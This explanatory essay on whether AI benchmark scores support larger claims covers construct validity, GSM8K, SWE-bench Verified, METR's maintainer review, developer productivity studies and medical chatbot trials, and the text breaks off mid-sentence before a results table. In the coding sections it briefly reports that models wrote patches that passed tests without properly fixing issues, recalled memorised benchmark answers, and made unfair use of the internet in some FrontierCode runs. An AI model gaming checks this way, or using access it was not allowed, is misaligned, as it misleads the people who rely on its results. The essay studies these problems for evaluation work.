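# When a better AI evaluation score shows benefit, understanding or completeness

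## From a score to a larger claim

An AI evaluation is a procedure for giving an AI system tasks and scoring its outputs numerically. Most evaluations of language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text, are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a metric, the rule for calculating the score. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to decide which methods work, and buyers and regulators read them as evidence of what a system can do.

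Nearly everyone who uses an evaluation score wants to judge a larger claim, meaning a conclusion that goes beyond the score. For example, a hospital wants to know whether the system will help patients, and a school might want to know whether it understands arithmetic. The score can rise while the larger claim stays false, or stay low while the claim is true.

### The chain, with GSM8K as the example

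*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a chain of parts. The designer starts with a phenomenon, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, and picks a task that should draw on it. A system performs the task, a metric scores its outputs, and someone uses the score to make a claim about the phenomenon.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from OpenAI, is a convenient example because every link is simple. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes 8,500 word problems written by people, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total, 72.

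The phenomenon here is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is answering the problems. The metric is exact match: a final answer earns a mark if it equals the stored answer and earns nothing otherwise. For *n* test problems,

score = (number of problems where the final answer equals the stored answer) / *n*.

The formula uses nothing else from the output, so any working the model writes out does not affect its score. A score of 0.9 on the 1,000 test problems means only that 900 final answers matched.

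*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, lists GSM8K under mathematical reasoning. A reader might infer that "this model can reason", and then that "this model would make a good tutor". Each inference widens the claim and needs evidence that the 900 matches don't provide. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation from mathematics problems to logical reasoning. For the wider claims, the score is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for something hard to measure.

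### Benefit, understanding, completeness and truth

Larger claims about AI systems often come down to one of four words, and two of the four are ambiguous.

A system provides a benefit when it makes an outcome people care about better than it would have been without the system. Someone who takes a cold remedy and recovers within a week has benefited only if the cold would otherwise have lasted longer.

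"Understanding" can mean the model's grasp of a subject or people's grasp of how the model works. In the first sense, a pupil who can work out the change from an unfamiliar banknote understands subtraction, but one who has memorised the answers at the back of the book may not. In the second sense, most drivers understand little about their cars, while a mechanic can predict what will happen if a particular hose splits.

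A test is complete if it covers everything in the claim it is used to support. A driving test held only in daylight is incomplete evidence that someone can drive at night. An explanation is complete if it includes everything that matters to the behaviour. "The boiler broke" is an incomplete explanation of a cold house if somebody also left a window open.

A statement about the world (or about a model) is true when it agrees with how things are. A clock that runs five minutes fast shows a false time.

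None of these guarantees the others. The fast clock may get its owner to the station early, so a false reading can be beneficial, and an accurate timetable doesn't help someone who is walking. A doctor can grasp medicine very well and still give advice that patients can't follow. People chewed willow bark for pain long before anyone knew how it worked. Engineers know every logic gate in a pocket calculator, but that doesn't give the calculator a grasp of number. A good chess teacher grasps chess even though nobody can explain how her brain does it.

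Completeness is also separate from understanding and correctness. A plan of every cable in an office block may be a complete explanation of why the lights come on, but most tenants would learn nothing from it. If a house is cold because of a broken boiler and an open window, an explanation that also blames a working thermostat includes every real cause but is still partly false. A spelling test that includes every word on this week's list is complete for the claim that a pupil can spell those words, but full marks don't show that the pupil knows what they mean.

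### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem long before AI researchers did, because they also test for qualities they cannot observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute, such as hostility or the ability to plan experiments, that an investigator postulates in people and expects test performance to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what people take it to measure.

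In their main example, which is imaginary, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might just as well measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. If the test measures proneness to anxiety, scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and with results on an existing anxiety scale, whereas if it measures ambition, they should correlate with career aims. If the investigator finds the correlations with tenseness and the anxiety scale but not with career aims, anxiety becomes the better interpretation, at least until a new result contradicts it.

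Several kinds of evidence can support such an argument. Content validity means the test items fairly sample everything the claim covers. Predictive validity means the score forecasts an outcome measured later. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Convergent validity means the score correlates strongly with other measures of the same quality, and discriminant validity means it correlates less strongly with measures of different qualities.

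Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, apply convergent and discriminant validity to AI. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and those rankings should agree less with the ranking from a benchmark for something else. They acknowledge that psychologists ideally compare a new test with an established one, while AI has few benchmarks, if any, with established construct validity. Two reasoning benchmarks that disagree may both be defective, or they may rest on different and equally defensible ideas of reasoning.

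Cronbach and Meehl treated content, predictive and construct validity as separate types. Messick's chapter *Validity* (1989) included the other two within construct validity. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restates this view and adds that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The same GSM8K score can therefore be good evidence that a model solves school math word problems but poor evidence that it would tutor well.

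Validity is also a matter of degree, and sometimes an investigator can put rough numbers on it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, where creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. The test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity, and at most 84% can reflect it. Suppose the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that does draw on creativity. That gives a lower bound of 0.60² = 36%, which is tentative because the overlap might come from a part of the laboratory task that has nothing to do with creativity. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation. This range is wide, but it is more informative than just saying that the test is valid.

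### Four ways the step can break

The test may leave out part of what the claim covers, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. GSM8K needs no concept beyond early algebra, and a solver can do most of the problems without defining a variable, so the score is no evidence about geometry or proof. Some gaps are harder to notice from a test's label. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would be a bad guide to how well it handles large numbers.

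A system may also reach the score in another way. Messick mentions a sight-reading test in which the musician has already practised the piece, so the listener learns nothing about the musician's sight-reading from a good performance. This can happen in at least two ways with GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning, as when two mistakes cancel out. The model may also have learned from text that contained the test problems or very similar ones, which researchers call contamination. Under exact match, a recalled answer gets the same mark as a calculated one. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over the years.

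Under Goodhart's law, a proxy such as an evaluation score tends to lose its link to the goal once people or training optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart first proposed the idea in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, later reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). He was describing statistical regularities that break down when the authorities try to use them for control. One reason, quoted in McIntyre's (2000) short history of the law, is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of universities.

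Hospitals are a clearer example than central banking. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* describes what Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found when British hospitals had to see emergency patients within four hours. Managers brought in extra staff while waiting times were being measured and cancelled operations elsewhere. They also kept patients waiting in ambulances until they were sure of meeting the limit, because the four hours were counted from admission.

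AI developers can optimise for a benchmark by training on material that resembles it. *TinyGSM* (2023) generated GSM8K-style problems, and training on them raised a small model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%. Developers can also optimise for a benchmark unintentionally. When many groups try to improve on the same benchmark, the methods that stay in use are the ones that suit it, as Bean and colleagues point out.

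Goodhart's law describes a tendency, though, and training for a test does not always make its scores poor evidence. Cronbach and Meehl report the point that a pupil's mark is still good evidence of intellectual functioning if coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, but poor evidence if coaching improves only the mark. The same is true of a model that has practised on school word problems, and an evaluator can find out which case applies by testing it on other kinds of mathematics.

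The setting may also change when people are involved. A GSM8K problem states the quantities and ends with one definite question. A parent who uses a chatbot to check homework may leave out a number, ask about the wrong step, miss a mistake in the reply or disbelieve a correct answer. The child can then hand in the wrong answer even if the test is sound and the model is as good as its score, because the score measures only the model and not how the parent uses it. Messick treats whether a score's meaning carries over to another setting or population as a continuing empirical question, so an evaluator has to check.

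### Scores that understate

A score can also understate the quality it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl describe a mathematics test on which pupils often misread the questions, so a low mark may reflect poor reading. Messick uses the term construct-irrelevant difficulty for cases like this, where something extraneous makes the task harder and lowers the score. Output format can lower a language model's score in the same way. Cobbe and colleagues found that one of their models solved 20.6% of problems when it wrote out its steps, but 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

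The stored answers can also be wrong. In one sample problem that Cobbe and colleagues print, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 cans, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds 3 more cans to the total drunk, with no basis in the question, and gets 11. A model that answered 14 would be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to break them. Such errors matter little for a model that scores 50%, but more when comparing models that score 97% and 98%.

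When a score and an independent check disagree, the check may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl give the thermometer as an example. At first, people cared about a column of mercury only because it rose when things felt hotter, so they judged the thermometer against touch. Touch stopped being the standard because different observers agreed on the mercury reading, melting points came out nearly the same each time, and physicists eventually had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. An AI metric might one day replace the expert judgement originally used to check it, but it would first need a comparable record of agreement and successful prediction.

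## Code that passes tests and code that people can use

A bug can have many correct fixes, some with no lines in common, so programming benchmarks run the repaired program and check how it behaves instead of comparing the code with a single right answer. People often read a high score as evidence that a model can do a programmer's job, or that programmers who use it will produce more software that people want. Researchers have tested parts of these claims by asking people who run software projects, timing programmers and counting downloads.

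### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from twelve open-source projects. Each problem begins with an issue, a report of a fault or a missing feature. Somebody fixed the issue by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, then merged the pull request, making it part of the project.

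OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and it writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark software applies the patch and runs two sets of unit tests, which are short pieces of code that call part of the program and check the result. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, so it catches damage to features that already worked. The model sees neither set. For each problem,

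mark = 1 if every test in both sets passes, and 0 otherwise,

and the score is the average mark over the 500 problems.

OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, three to a problem, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. That score doesn't by itself show that the best models can resolve four out of five real issues.

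### Maintainers review the same patches

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checked this kind of conclusion in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. The patches addressed issues drawn from the 95 in the benchmark that belong to these projects.

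The maintainers reviewed each patch as they would a real pull request. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also removed debugging files that the models had left behind and asked the maintainers not to insist on new tests, both of which helped the models.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions, so METR needed a baseline. It mixed in 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged in real life. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%:

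adjusted rate = (share of the model's patches that maintainers accept) / (share of human patches that they accept).

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test score needs no adjustment, because every human repair passes the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Both gaps are percentages of all issues, including those where the model's patch failed the tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

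The size of the gap depends heavily on the 68% baseline. METR calculated its error margins as if that figure were exact, but with 47 patches the ordinary sampling error is about 13 points either way. A baseline of 55% would turn the 34% in the example into 62%, and one of 81% would turn it into 42%. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs, which were already in their projects, and this would make the baseline too high.

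Many of the human repairs that the maintainers refused seem to have been nearly acceptable. The maintainers also rated how close each patch came to something they would merge, and the human repairs averaged about 90%. METR repeated its analysis with a lower bar, counting any patch rated above 80% as a success. The models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

Maintainers could give one of three main reasons for refusing a patch. The code might be of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. It might break something else in the project, or it might not fix the issue at all. All three kinds turned up among patches that had passed every test. The mix changed from model to model:

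- Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue.
- Claude 4 Opus gained little in acceptance over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, many of its unsuccessful patches now passed the tests and fell short only on quality.
- Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

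How much a patch helps depends on what is wrong with it. A maintainer can tidy up a clumsy patch that works and may still save time by using it, but a patch that passes the tests without fixing the fault could take more time than it saves.

METR also found that acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance improved faster than test scores. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstated how many patches were ready to merge, but weak evidence that the overstatement was growing.

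METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, because it thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks they normally run on a pull request.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said AI capabilities double every three to six months and that even a tenfold gap closes quickly at that rate. He may well be right about the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but that doesn't settle whether passing the tests is good evidence that a patch is mergeable on the harder work people now give to newer models.

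### Tests that reject correct code

Test scores can also be too low. For its February 2026 article, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 82 of the 138 (59.4%), they found faults in the tests or the description that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

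In 49 of the 82, the tests require a detail that the description leaves out. For example, the tests for a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, but this name does not appear in the issue. If a model fixes the fault correctly with a function of another name, the tests stop with an error. In another 26 problems, the tests cover features that the model was not asked to add. For example, a pull request for sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues. The benchmark's description includes only one of them, but its tests check all three.

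The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. To score higher, a model has to guess the missing details or have learned them in training.

OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't mention, yet the model's written reasoning included both the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For certain problems, all of them could reproduce the human repair or specific wording from the description. The same kind of contamination may also have raised GSM8K scores. Contamination raises the SWE-bench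 score while the faulty tests lower it, so a small rise could come from better programming or better recall. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

It later withdrew that recommendation. Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions, and they found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, five to a task, and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the 731. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. This estimate leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that passed the filter, since those were not reviewed in detail.

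Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified. Others had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. Engineers chose this problem most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Weak tests are one reason a patch can pass and still deserve the rejections that METR's maintainers gave.

METR also looked for tests that reject correct code, and found very few. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one of the 27 issues, or 3.7%. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two samples are very different. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests were most likely to be found. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check in just three projects, and METR did not select them at random.

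Another difference is that OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR asked whether they had rejected one. A problem can have an unfair test and still receive a bad patch that should fail. The number of cases is also small. Even if the 27 cases were a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

If the tests reject more good patches than METR assumed, the true gap is smaller than 24.2 points, because METR counted all of those patches as refusals. The finding that maintainers would refuse about half of the patches that pass doesn't depend on this assumption.

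### A test of mergeable code with 2026 models

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's review with models from 2026. The closest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers built from projects they look after. The maintainers wrote down what they would require of a patch and which failures would stop them from merging it. Grading combines unit tests, automatic limits on how much code a patch may change, and a language model that judges quality against the maintainers' criteria. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score.

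One task is to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a unit test that compares the output would pass. But the patch fails the maintainer's criteria, because if somebody later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

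Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures aren't comparable with METR's, because Cognition chose hard tasks, no maintainer reads the individual patches, and the figures are quality scores, not acceptance rates. They also combine correctness with quality, so they don't show how many working patches a maintainer would refuse. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject. The benchmark has also kept changing. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, and notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

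### From accepted patches to faster programmers

A patch that a maintainer would accept isn't necessarily a benefit, because explaining the task to the model, waiting for the patch, and reading and correcting it may take longer than doing the work by hand. METR measured the total time in a randomised trial in early 2025 (abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

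In its report on a follow-up trial, METR (2026) recalls that tasks in the earlier trial took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. These results can both be true because the benchmark measures what a model does alone, while the trial measured how AI affected the time experts took on code they already knew very well. METR thinks the maintainers' refusals make the slowdown slightly less surprising.

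The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

However, METR doubts that they are accurate. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial was therefore missing some of the people and tasks that AI could help most. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while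 an agent was busy, and struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR believes that AI probably did speed these developers up by early 2026, but it calls the data very weak evidence about how much.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to estimate what the missing tasks and people might add. It estimated a 20% speed-up under assumptions chosen to favour large gains, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole. The author presents the 20% estimate as a way to explore the selection problem, not as a best guess.

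Asking people directly produces much larger numbers. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR questions the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew that participants in earlier research had misjudged how much AI helped them.

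### More code, and how much of it people use

Company records avoid the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that, in June 2025, set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. An engineer can raise that number by splitting one change into two, so Goodhart's law is an obvious worry.

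Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared that with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over the same months. Their cautious estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

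The engineers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Output rose when each developer started using AI and changed little when the company announced the target. But He and colleagues note that none of their checks measures the value of the extra code.

Human reviewers could not keep up, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by automated AI rose from about 19% to 84%. METR could check test scores against maintainers' decisions because a person had read every patch. At this company, merging became weaker evidence of quality because people reviewed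 a smaller share of pull requests.

Even so, the share of changes that the company later undid did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would not reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which was not statistically significant. The weaker result in older repositories fits with the slowdown METR found in mature projects.

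In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Among developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, the number of commits, or small saved changes to the code, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by 30%.

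Demirer and colleagues think that human work holds back the later stages. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort such as reviewing. How far a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. Suppose that code *c* and human effort *h* count equally and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

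output = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights produce such a ceiling as long as people do some of the work.

Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience.

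The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more than three months to discover good ones. The data fit both explanations. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own use. If an AI tool helped an accounts department replace a bad spreadsheet, the benefit would not appear in download counts.

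## Medical chatbots that pass the exam and the people who use them

Language models can now pass medical licensing exams, and many people ask them about symptoms, though most patients can't judge whether a diagnosis is sound. An exam score is evidence of the model's medical knowledge. It doesn't show whether people who consult the model make better decisions or end up healthier, because that depends on what they tell it and what they do with the reply.

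### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, the lead author of *Measuring what Matters*, also led a randomised trial of whether chatbots improve people's medical decisions (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about everyday illness. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

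Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose one of the five options and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. A response counted as correct on conditions if it named at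 least one from the doctors' list.

### Where the right answer was lost

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When participants described the scenarios to the same models, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers.

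Part of the fall from 95% to about 70% came from what participants typed. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

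The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two participants each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency, and the messages were very similar. But only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. That detail may explain some of the difference.

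The fall from about 70% to under 34.5% happened after the model had already shown the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than someone copying names from the conversation at random.

### What the control group did better

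Participants with a chatbot did significantly worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. The abstract understates this by saying they were "no better than the control group" both at naming conditions and at choosing what to do. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the number of successes for each failure. If a third of chatbot users succeed, their odds are 0.5, so the control group's odds are 0.88, which means a success rate of about 47%.

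There was no significant difference between chatbot users and the control group in choosing what to do. Fewer than 44.2% of the chatbot users' choices matched the doctors' answer, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Even on their own, the models did less well on this task, with 56.3% correct, so there was less accuracy to lose when people used them.

Choosing the right service is closer to a benefit than naming the condition, because a student who goes to hospital with a brain bleed doesn't need to know what it is called. In the University of Oxford's statement *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warned that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the chatbots' advice was clearly dangerous, but the trial doesn't show that asking a chatbot is more dangerous than searching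 the web, since both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were and chose the right service about equally often.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients gave no warning

The researchers checked whether scores on MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing questions, would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. Yet on several topics where a model scored more than 80%, fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right. Across scenarios, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. Some topics had very few questions (tinnitus had six), so the comparison could have missed a weak relationship.

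An exam question supplies the relevant findings and a short list of possible answers. In the trial, participants had to decide which symptoms to report and which suggestions to believe. MedQA tests neither decision, which is an example of what Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real people would do, even though they converse with the model. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of these conversations, far more often than real participants did. They were also too alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one.

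The simulation barely showed which scenarios people would find hard, which would have made it useful even though it was too optimistic. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing a service and no higher at naming conditions. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios per model. A likely reason for the poor match is that instructing GPT-4o to act as if it doesn't know which symptoms matter does not remove that knowledge from the model.

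### How far the trial's result extends

The participants used the models between August and October 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do better too. More medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the old models already got 95% right when working alone. To improve users' results, a newer model would have to draw out the missing symptoms and make its best suggestion stand out. Newer models may well be better at this, but the trial didn't test them.

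The participants were also not ill, and they earned £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache knows when it began without rereading a paragraph, and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions. But real patients may be frightened, and they don't have a tidy summary of their symptoms to copy from. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The control group was role-playing too, so the comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than the percentages.

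The trial measured agreement with doctors about imaginary patients, so nobody's health could improve or get worse. That agreement is still a proxy for benefit, although a much closer one than an exam score.

### ChatGPT Health and the one-letter answer

A test can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had said the problem was nothing serious. The prompt required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) through C (see a doctor within 24 to 48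 hours) to D (go to the emergency department now).

The study reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. This figure is based on 64 responses to four cases, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of those responses, 33 under-triaged the patient, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. In a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged. Combining the two sets gives 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often it under-triages emergencies in general, because that depends on which emergencies its users have.

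David Fraile Navarro and two colleagues blamed the exam-style format in a March 2026 reply. The prompt required the model to choose a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. They wrote their own version of the asthma case and tested it 25 times per format on each of five models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to give a letter and 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models recommended it all 25 times in both formats.

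The revised paper adds a second experiment, and its results complicate the argument. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the original 60 cases through six models. They used either the original wording or a patient-style rewrite with the same facts, and asked for either a letter or a free answer. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free answers into letters, including their own. On the four emergency cases, the under-triage rates were:

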